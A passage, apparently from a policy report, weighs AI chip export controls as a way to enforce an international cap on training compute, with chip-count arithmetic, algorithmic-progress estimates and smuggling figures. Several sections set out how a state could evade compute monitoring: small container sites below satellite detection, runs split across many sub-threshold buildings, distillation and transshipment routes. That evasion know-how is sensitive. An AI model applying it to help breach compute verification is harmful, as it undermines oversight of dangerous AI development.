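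If states could buy chips by following the compute cap without joining, someone would have to check that they followed it. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, allows trade with non-parties that issue equivalent permits, and wildlife traders used such countries to make illegal goods look legal. Members responded by accepting permits only from non-parties that had given the treaty's secretariat details of their permit offices and scientific bodies. An unverified promise to respect a compute cap would be just as easy to abuse.

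### Two American attempts

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a worldwide system of rewards. It sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, could expect refusal. Most countries fell in between, and each was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. The US would double that limit for any government that signed an agreement to align its export controls and security standards with American ones.

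The reward for signing was about 50,000 chips, and the rule did not require governments to limit their own training. The ceiling also would not have kept anyone under a cap as low as MIRI's. The drafters' figures imply that 50,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. A quota large enough to be worth having will usually let a member break a low cap, so a coalition that rewards members with chips has to monitor how they use them.

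BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have signed. Many countries in the middle group had been able to buy chips without a limit, and the scheme would have begun by imposing one. Barrett's warning about legitimacy applies because one country set the terms for all the others.

Since then, bargaining with individual countries has gained support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended AI partnerships with states including Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours, which the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats as a diplomatic breakthrough. Access to American technology was probably part of the attraction. But a government gives up much less by joining a partnership than by forgoing larger models, so this is weak evidence that offering chips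 could persuade states to adhere to a cap.

The second attempt is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed a set of protective laws. Its export clause would require the Commerce Secretary to "prohibit the export, reexport, or in-country transfer of computing infrastructure hardware" when the hardware is meant for large-scale AI and the destination "does not have in effect statutes or regulations that are comparable" to those laws. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the purpose is to stop a global race.

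This is a very demanding form of conditional supply. Comparable laws would have to include government approval of AI products before release, protection against job losses, a public share in the industry's wealth, and data centers that create union jobs without raising electricity bills. A country that strictly limited training compute but had none of the labor rules might not qualify. The export ban would start on the day of enactment, although the American laws that set the standard do not exist yet and the bill has no test for what is comparable. The ban also covers only hardware, so a foreign company could still rent chips in an American data center. The scheme resembles Nordhaus's $100 club, whose requirements are so demanding that most countries would rather take the penalty than join.

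Export controls also appear in a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar. The bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls. This is closer to containment, since the summary includes no promise of chips for countries that cooperate. Neither bill has become law.

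### States that expect to win

A government that expects to build superintelligence first, and to control it, may care little about losing access to chips for ordinary business. Suppose winning would be worth 40 to such a state, and it gives itself a one-in-four chance. Racing is then worth 10, whereas the state in the table saved only 4 by staying out. Even if suppliers cut it off completely, it would stay out, because joining is worth only 6. Nordhaus's regions similarly stayed out at $100 a ton.

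That calculation leaves out the effect of denial on the race. A state without chips will find it hard to train a frontier model, whereas a tariff on a country's exports does not stop it from burning coal. If denial brought the state's chance of winning below 15 percent, racing would be worth less than 6 and joining would be better. Denial can therefore induce a state like this to join only if it already does much to contain it, and 40 percent evasion might be far too much for that.

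Few countries are in that position. The United States and China have the strongest reasons to think they could win, and the MIRI draft needs both as founders, so something other than a supply ban would have to bring them in. Most other governments have no frontier developer and would face a chip shortage if they stayed out. They are the states most likely to respond to a reward. Their membership would not directly stop a determined racer, but it would leave fewer countries where that racer could buy diverted chips, rent computing power or hide a project.

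## The case that denial leaks, provokes and wears out

Both containment and inducement need chip denial to keep hurting outsiders for as long as the cap lasts, which could be decades. Critics expect developers and smugglers to find ways around denial, and excluded states to build their own chips. They also expect governments to resist it because they see it as an American weapon in a race for AI or because they had no say in it. Each objection could be right even if the others were wrong.

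### No single point of control lasts

Chatham House, a London foreign-affairs institute, argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that people will eventually get around any single point of control. Demand for AI makes smuggling profitable, and the institute thinks the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it, though it gives no figures. Brokers and resellers similarly helped the spyware trade expand despite export controls. Developers also learn to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek released a competitive model far more cheaply than its US rivals, which Chatham House attributes to better memory management and synthetic training data.

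Chatham House adds that countries gain from AI by using it widely, and that smaller models are often good enough for this. If small models provide most of the economic benefit, an outsider loses less by going without the best chips, which mainly weakens denial as an inducement to join the cap.

The institute would keep export controls but also have governments set compute thresholds for training powerful models, limit who may query a finished model and how many queries they may run, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to get around all of these measures than one or two. Governments would have to adopt common rules, because evasion tends to happen in the gaps between national systems.

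The first of these layers is much like a compute cap and would not bind a state outside the agreement. The other two extend denial to members' models and rented chips. They would hurt an outsider that depends on members' data centers but would not stop one that already had enough chips of its own.

Restricting one way of getting compute can also push demand to another. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the US-based Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) expect some firms to buy or smuggle more hardware if renting becomes harder. If the best chips are available only by rental, demand may move to cloud companies in countries with looser rules. A user can also split a large job among many small rentals. Members of the institute's working group thought that if a job could run on about ten clusters, governments might have to cut the monitoring threshold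 to a tenth, which would bring more ordinary researchers and companies under scrutiny.

The MIRI draft has a wider margin because it sets the monitoring threshold for training at 10^22 FLOP. A developer would have to split a run at the cap into more than 100 pieces to avoid notice. Chip denial is also only one part of MIRI's plan.

Defenders can also point out that hardware limits still hurt. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that when BIS restricted overseas rentals in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said "It sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-center plans. These reactions suggest that neither company had found a way to do without more chips.

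Chip controls can hurt a country's AI developers and still leave them enough compute to exceed a low cap. DeepSeek trained R1, which exceeds MIRI's proposed cap on training compute, more than two years after the US first restricted chip exports to China.

### Denial gives outsiders a reason to build

When firms can buy the best foreign chips, their country's own chipmakers have few customers. The Chinese government pressed firms for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally performed better. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the controls gave Chinese firms their own reason to support Chinese suppliers, because those that relied on foreign chips now risked losing their supply. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026),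 the Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing argues that Nvidia's advantage weakens as Chinese customers adapt their software to local chips.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has made a similar argument for years. In May 2025 he said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up their work (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). He also said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. That drop is weak evidence for his argument, because a rule that stops Nvidia from selling its best chips in China would reduce its share even if Chinese production never grew.

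Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in the question. Huang has valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion (ABC News, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest too, since it competes with Chinese developers that want those chips.

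In the Asia Society essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo, a partner at a business consultancy, argues that the controls led to rapid substitution and that China's leading toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. He cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls impose significant costs on the American firms that make the protected technology. Lost sales leave those firms with less money for research, so denial could reduce the technical lead it depends on.

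Some economists outside the industry also expect China to rely less on American suppliers. Tan Kong Yam, an emeritus professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China has learned it cannot depend on the goodwill of American corporate leaders. A government could learn this from a threatened ban as well as an actual one.

The illustrative example with ten states shows why the effect is hard to reverse. An outsider without chips has 4, and would have 6 if it joined. If it could replace everything it had lost by building its own industry, it would have 9 before spending 3 on the plants and 1 on running them. That would leave 5, so it would do better to join. But a state that has already built the plants, perhaps because it feared a ban, cannot get the 3 back. It would have 8 outside and 6 inside, so it stays out. A coalition therefore has good reason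 to offer a reliable supply early, before outsiders have invested.

Defenders of denial reply that selling chips does not stop a determined government from building its own industry. Washington reopened H200 sales in January 2026, and Tang and Tran saw no sign that this changed China's plans. Beijing reportedly let some buyers import foreign chips only if they also bought a minimum amount of Chinese ones. It later held up a shipment of about 600,000 H200s, according to Kok and colleagues. Such a country can use imported chips to cover its shortages while it builds its own industry, so the seller gives up its leverage and gains little or no delay.

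A motive to build chips is also not enough without the tools to make them. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, McGuire calls controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced chips one of Washington's most powerful instruments. Under a joint US-Chinese cap, most states outside it would have a reason to make AI chips but no industry capable of making them. The argument that denial pushes states toward self-sufficiency is much stronger if China stays outside the cap and can supply the others.

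### Chip controls as a weapon in a race

A coalition enforcing a compute cap would use much the same agencies and lists of goods that Washington has used to stay ahead of China. McGuire defends the US controls as critical to American leadership in AI. Triolo notes that some supporters connect them to a race for superintelligence, which they expect to give the winner a decisive advantage. An outside government could reasonably suspect that a cap had the same purpose.

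Chinese officials have objected to the controls from the start. In October 2022, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning accused Washington of politicizing and weaponizing technology and trade (Jeong, *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*). After Washington warned companies in May 2025 against using Huawei's AI chips, the commerce ministry told it to "respect other nations' rights to technological development" (China Daily). Washington softened the wording, but the ministry still called the guidance discriminatory (CGTN, 2025). In June 2026, the ministry again accused the United States of abusing export controls in the name of national security (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026).

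In its May 2025 response, the ministry also warned that anyone who helped to enforce the American measures might break Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. If China stayed outside a cap and took the same view of the cap's enforcement, a chip supplier with business in China could face penalties there for obeying the coalition.

In Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), Yao Xu and Li Chenyao make a broader complaint, based on a leaked BIS draft that would have applied worldwide. The draft would have conditionally exempted buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and required larger buyers to get American approval. For projects with more than 200,000 chips, the host government would have had to give security assurances, and the recipient would have had to invest in American AI. BIS withdrew the draft in March 2026, but Yao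 and Li take it as a sign that Washington wants to turn its technical lead into political power and income. They expect this to split AI development into an American camp and another that has to develop independently.

A government that shares this view will doubt the promised reward as well as the cap's purpose. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told Global Times that Washington eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences.

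An outsider may also retaliate. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and magnets in April 2025, and Triolo thinks this was mainly a response to American technology controls. The requirement came two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, so the chip controls were not the only cause. But it showed that a target can restrict something its suppliers need. American missile guidance systems contain rare earth magnets, and Triolo thinks replacing the Chinese supply will take years. Few other outsiders have comparable leverage.

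The defenders' best answer is that a cap would bind the suppliers too. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's computing power while American companies trained ever larger models. Under the MIRI draft those companies would have to stop too, and a government trying to win a race would have little reason to require that. China would also help run the agreement from the beginning. The Chinese statements are all about one-sided American controls, so they don't rule out a different response to a shared limit.

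That answer is less convincing if the cap leaves the founders ahead. The owners of American data centers could keep running existing models on a scale few others could match. An outsider might accept that the founders sincerely feared superintelligence and still think they chose a convenient moment to stop.

### Who decides who may compute

States outside the rivalry can also lose access to chips. The November 2026 rule requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion to China. Queiroz (2026) explains in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio à China* that Washington decides on sales by its own security criteria rather than banning them outright. The rule could affect the Brazilian government's purchase of a supercomputer.

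Abrão (2026) reported in *Lula defende soberania digital* that in August 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva defended digital sovereignty and said Brazil was ready for the "era of AI", without competing with China or the United States. By late November the chip restrictions had helped revive Lula's quarrel with Trump, according to Galão (2026) in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*.

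Singapore responded more mildly. Its government said it was discussing the rule with American officials and did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Because a trading center has much to lose from a quarrel with its suppliers, Singapore might have said this even if it considered the rule unfair. Still, its response suggests that some governments will cooperate with rules they did not write.

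Complaints from excluded countries helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, according to The Star's *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings* (2025). A coalition would need such countries to inspect cargo, check who rents their data centers and report suspicious buyers. Governments that resent the system can enforce it halfheartedly without leaving it.

Inspections raise a further problem. Yao and Li object that the BIS draft could have let American officials enter data centers abroad and read their operating logs, which would put the buildings partly under Washington's management. A compute cap needs inspections at least as intrusive.

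A treaty could address much of this by offering every state the same terms and sending international inspectors to American and Chinese sites too. The MIRI draft does both, but its two-member Executive Council would leave smaller members little say over the limits. The draft's supporters can reply that these countries now have no say in whether an American or Chinese company builds something that could kill their citizens. That will persuade governments that believe in the danger, but the others are likely to object as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have.

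### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about five questions. They are best answered in order, because judging whether a leak is too large requires knowing how few chips a forbidden training run needs.

1. **How tight must denial be?** If a few hundred chips are enough to exceed the cap in a reasonable time, containment has almost no room for error. Inducement can survive much larger leaks.
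2. **How much leaks?** Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, consider the trade records on servers that reach China through third countries proof of large-scale smuggling. A smaller outsider would have less money and fewer middlemen, and if China joined, its customs officers would be working for the coalition.
3. **Can members close cloud access?** The November 2026 rule covers data centers outside the United States, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside it and use them from abroad. A coalition would have to close such gaps in every member country, or supervise rented chips well enough to detect forbidden training.
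4. **Can outsiders build their own chips?** This matters most if China stays out. If China joins, the question is whether any other country could build an industry without the coalition's tools, and how long it would take.
5. **Will the suppliers stay united?** Chatham House warns that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. It advises middle powers to diversify their digital infrastructure so that no single actor controls every layer. If they take that advice, a coalition will have more suppliers to keep in agreement.

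## How small a leak would break a cap

The number of chips that an outsider needs for a forbidden training run comes from one formula:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second of one chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training)

About 325 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would cost about $10 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. The chip count assumes that each H100 achieves 40 percent of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, because chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the draft, would take about five years to reach the cap.

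Other proposals set the limit much higher. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four name a figure: 10^24 in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10^27 in two others. The number of chips rises in step with the cap:

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for a 90-day run at 40% of 16-bit speed | H100s for a one-year run at the same speed | H100s for a 90-day run at 50% of 8-bit speed |
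|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 80 | 130 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 8,000 | 13,000 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 80,000 | 130,000 |

The last column uses the MIRI drafters' assumptions about speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. An outsider that can wait a year needs a quarter as many chips, while one that reaches 20 percent of peak speed needs twice as many. The formula covers only one successful run. A team that used nine times as much computing on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run would need ten times the chips, or ten times as long.

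Newer chips reduce the count again. *AI chips*, a collection of market data from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s. About 130 of those TPUs could do the work of 325 H100s. All of these adjustments are far smaller than the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps.

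Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If each were as fast as an H100, a leak of one chip in 62,000 would be enough to break a cap of 10^24 in 90 days. Breaking a cap of 10^27 in the same time would take one in 62. They also think on the order of a million chips may have no traceable owner, which is enough for about 3,000 simultaneous runs of 10^24 or three of 10^27.

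A site's size also affects whether anyone notices it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. They cite a test in which an image classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling outside, so an outsider could house the 325 in four containers. A 90-day run at 10^26 would need a site large enough for satellites to detect, but a year-long run would need 8,000 chips and might go unnoticed.

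It is therefore close to hopeless to stop every outsider from exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but feasible to hold most countries below 10^27. However, one breach of the lower cap would not be a disaster, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today would probably be weaker than many that already exist. The drafters fear a model well beyond the present frontier, and nobody knows how many operations that would take. If it takes 10^27, an outsider with 325 chips would need almost 250 years to train it with today's methods. In that case, the lower cap leaves a margin between the first breach and the model the drafters fear, while a cap of 10^27 leaves none.

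### How better algorithms shrink the number

That margin shrinks as algorithms and training data improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same capability would take 27 times fewer operations, so 12 chips could do in 90 days what now takes 325 chips. That training run would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would not exceed the cap.

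Newer estimates range widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end. It analyzed a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. With the data and model size held constant, the computing needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and found that methods shared across the field cut the computing needed for a given test score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, a little over threefold a year. The smallest amount of computing that any major developer used to reach one modest score fell much faster, by a factor of 50 in about two years.

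Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for algorithmic progress, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post from MIRI's team, tracked the smallest amount of computing used to reach each of a series of scores between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, and the post's overall estimate is 20-fold.

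The table applies four of these rates. The last column shows how long it would be before 325 chips running for 90 days could match the result of a 10^27 FLOP run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source | H100s needed after three years to match today's 325 | Years until 325 H100s match today's 325,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 79 | 15 |
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 12 | 6 |
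| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1, running for a month | 3 |
| 20-fold | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 1, running for four days | 2 |

MIRI's team expects that a state with few chips would need many years to cancel the coalition's hardware advantage. This holds at the lowest rate but not at the two highest, and even 15 years is shorter than the decades the drafters think a halt might have to last.

The fastest rates probably overstate what an outsider could do alone. The MIRI post measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Later developers know that the goal is possible and can often train on the leader's outputs. A critic in the comments adds that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that newer models make up for less training by computing longer over each answer. The critic still predicted that the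 training compute needed for one score would fall roughly 13-fold within a year, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret the rate.

Progress beyond the frontier may depend on having many chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured to the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI reports that in the same experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Those runs are tiny, so the estimates for large models are long extrapolations. If the pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and an outsider with a fixed stock of chips would get less of it.

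Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review that supports the same conclusion. The largest past advances took a great deal of computing to develop and test, and researchers could not simply find them on small models and scale them up. Skill also matters, since Mertens and colleagues found some developers of smaller models up to 61 times as efficient as others. A newcomer might therefore need many times the chips in these tables to get the same result. Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of computing.

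However, the contest Gundlach studied shows that people can make steady gains with eight chips, half the number the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Some of those gains would not carry over to larger models.

AI systems might also take over the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49 percent of simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, on which existing estimates differ about tenfold. The model leaves out any shortage of computing for training and experiments, which denial would cause. Even so, a government could not safely assume that an outsider with a fixed stock of chips would make little progress.

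A rate between 1.6 and 3 seems more plausible than 10 or 20 for an outsider that has to invent its own methods. A ban on research in member states would slow such an outsider further by leaving it less to copy. The higher rates are a better guide for an outsider that only wants to match what members' models can already do.

### Copied abilities and scattered chips

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is often the way to match an existing model with the least computing. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early and very small language model that kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it was trained on and took about 3 percent as much computing to train. If a modern model allowed the same saving, ten chips could replace 325. Distillation is a standard method, though a saving that large may not carry over to modern models.

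Distillation helps most up to the level of the teacher model. If a cap stops members from training stronger models, an outsider could approach the best of their existing ones with relatively little compute, but would then have no stronger model to learn from. Since members may keep using models trained with far more than 10^24 operations, the outsider could still far exceed the capabilities that 10^24 operations would normally produce. Denying it chips would not prevent this unless members also limited its access to those models.

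An outsider can also take an openly released model and train it further. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models already released, and rely on this limit to prevent large changes to them. By the formula, 33 chips could reach the limit in 90 days and 16 chips in six months.

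Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report their own computing use. None has an independent technical check that would reveal distillation, further training or a run split between sites. A coalition would have even less information about developers in a state that refused inspections.

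Splitting a training run between sites, known as distributed training, does not reduce the number of chips needed, and may increase it because links between buildings are slower than links inside one. If chips achieved 20 percent of peak speed instead of 40, the run would need 650 chips instead of 325. But an outsider would no longer need to keep all its chips in one place. It could spread the 650 chips across 41 ordinary buildings, with no more than 16 in each, and some of the buildings could be in other countries.

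The method is improving. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) over the internet, among participants who did not have to trust one another. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. All three depend on a cooperative government. Against a state outside the cap, the coalition would have to rely on his fourth suggestion, having intelligence agencies look for the sites.

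### Chips an outsider already owns

Some of these chips will be in place before the cap begins. Scher and colleagues put an AI chip's life at a few years, but that figure probably reflects when owners replace chips as much as when the chips break. A state outside the cap that cannot buy replacements will run its old chips for longer.

Suppose one chip in five fails each year. A state that starts with 10,000 H100s and gets no more would take about 15 years to fall below the 325 needed to reach a cap of 10^24 in 90 days. If half failed each year, it would take about five. At the one-in-five rate, the state would need only 65 new chips a year to keep 325 running. If the cap were 10^27, it would need 65,000 a year to stay able to reach it.

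Chip failures reduce an outsider's ability to produce a given AI capability only if they outpace improvements in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become 1.6 times as efficient each year, more than 37 percent of the chips would have to fail annually. The threshold rises to 67 percent for threefold annual progress and 90 percent for tenfold. If one chip in five failed each year, a stock of 1,000 would shrink to 512 in three years, but with 1.6-fold annual progress, those 512 could do the work of about 2,100 chips today.

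According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a stock equal to one quarter's sales today would equal about a sixteenth of a quarter's sales in three years. An outsider's old chips could still complete a run of fixed size, but the outsider would find it ever harder to compete with members in selling AI services, which adds to the pressure to join. The MIRI draft's limits on chip production would weaken that pressure.

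*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year for anyone who can still buy chips. A buyer of smuggled chips benefits from both trends, while an outsider that cannot get new chips benefits only from better algorithms.

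### Three kinds of outsider

**A state with few chips.** Suppose a country has 100 H100s spread among its universities and companies. If it gathered them, it could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in just under ten months. With 225 more, which would cost about $7 million, it could finish in 90 days. Denial can hardly prevent a run of this size, but a 10^27 FLOP run would take the original 100 chips 800 years with today's methods. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, it would be six or seven years before those chips could produce an equivalent model in one year. Denial works best against a state like this, provided that the coalition is worried about models far beyond the cap and keeps the country from copying stronger ones. Most governments are in this position, and few have developers who could use the chips as efficiently as the leading companies.

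A state with large imported data centers holding 50,000 H100s could break the lowest cap within a day, and could reach 10^26 in two months and 10^27 in 19 months. Refusing it more chips would change nothing at first. If one chip in five failed each year, then after about two years it could no longer complete a run of 10^26 in 90 days, but it could still complete one of 10^24 in that time for another two decades.

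The coalition would have other ways to put pressure on this state. Fifty thousand chips draw about 50 megawatts, so the sites are easy to find and watch, and they are hard to protect from attack. The owners also need spare parts and, eventually, replacements. Offering the state new chips in return for inspections would probably achieve more than denial alone. Members would do best to make the offer before the cap begins, because the state could finish a forbidden run in the cap's first weeks.

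Outside the coalition's own suppliers, China is the only plausible example of a state with its own chip industry. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it makes itself, while the United States has 72 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million chips to China. If each matched an H100, under a third of them could perform 10^27 operations in 90 days. But many are weaker, and their owners would have to gather them in one place or link them over long distances. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

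A state that makes its own chips can also replace those that fail. If it made the equivalent of 100,000 H100s a year and a fifth of its stock failed annually, the stock would settle at 500,000, which is more than enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Denying it foreign chips would not keep it under any of the four proposed caps.

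## What chip smuggling since 2022 shows

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90 percent confidence. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

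### Counting from both ends

Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, its researchers added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000.

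That result depends heavily on what share of smuggling is detected, and there is very little evidence about this. The researchers assumed about a quarter is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thought anything from 10 to 80 percent was plausible. If 200,000 of the alleged chips really reached China, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply a total of 2 million smuggled chips, and a rate of 80 percent would imply 250,000.

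Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the list: the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for none having done so. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and might have ties to China.

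At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by what each might sell. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Reporters counted dealers less often in 2025 than in 2024, so the later figures involve more guesswork.

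Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, which narrowed the range. The low end of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either one alone. The narrower range is justified only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons, but some of the same cases appear in both.

In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist had made an earlier estimate, with a median of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They simulated two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from manufacturers and send some on to China. As a rough check, they also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips.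 The advertised stocks implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist considered the data unreliable.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2024, 169,000 chips, is close to the CNAS estimate. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of dealers and their sales from the CNAS model. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk made a third estimate, also starting from the CNAS figure.

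*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, since a smuggler has to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but has less reason to do so in China, where selling these chips is legal. The figures can also differ because countries classify goods or record their origin differently.

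If the whole $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Adding that number to Epoch AI's total could count the same servers twice.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling also grew, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Tighter US rules were part of the reason. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. When the United States allowed H20 sales again, demand on the grey market seemed to fall at first. A coalition that refused to sell an outsider any AI chips would therefore probably face more determined smuggling than one that still sold it weaker models.

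### How the Super Micro scheme allegedly worked

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers built by Super Micro, a California company. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker whom they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

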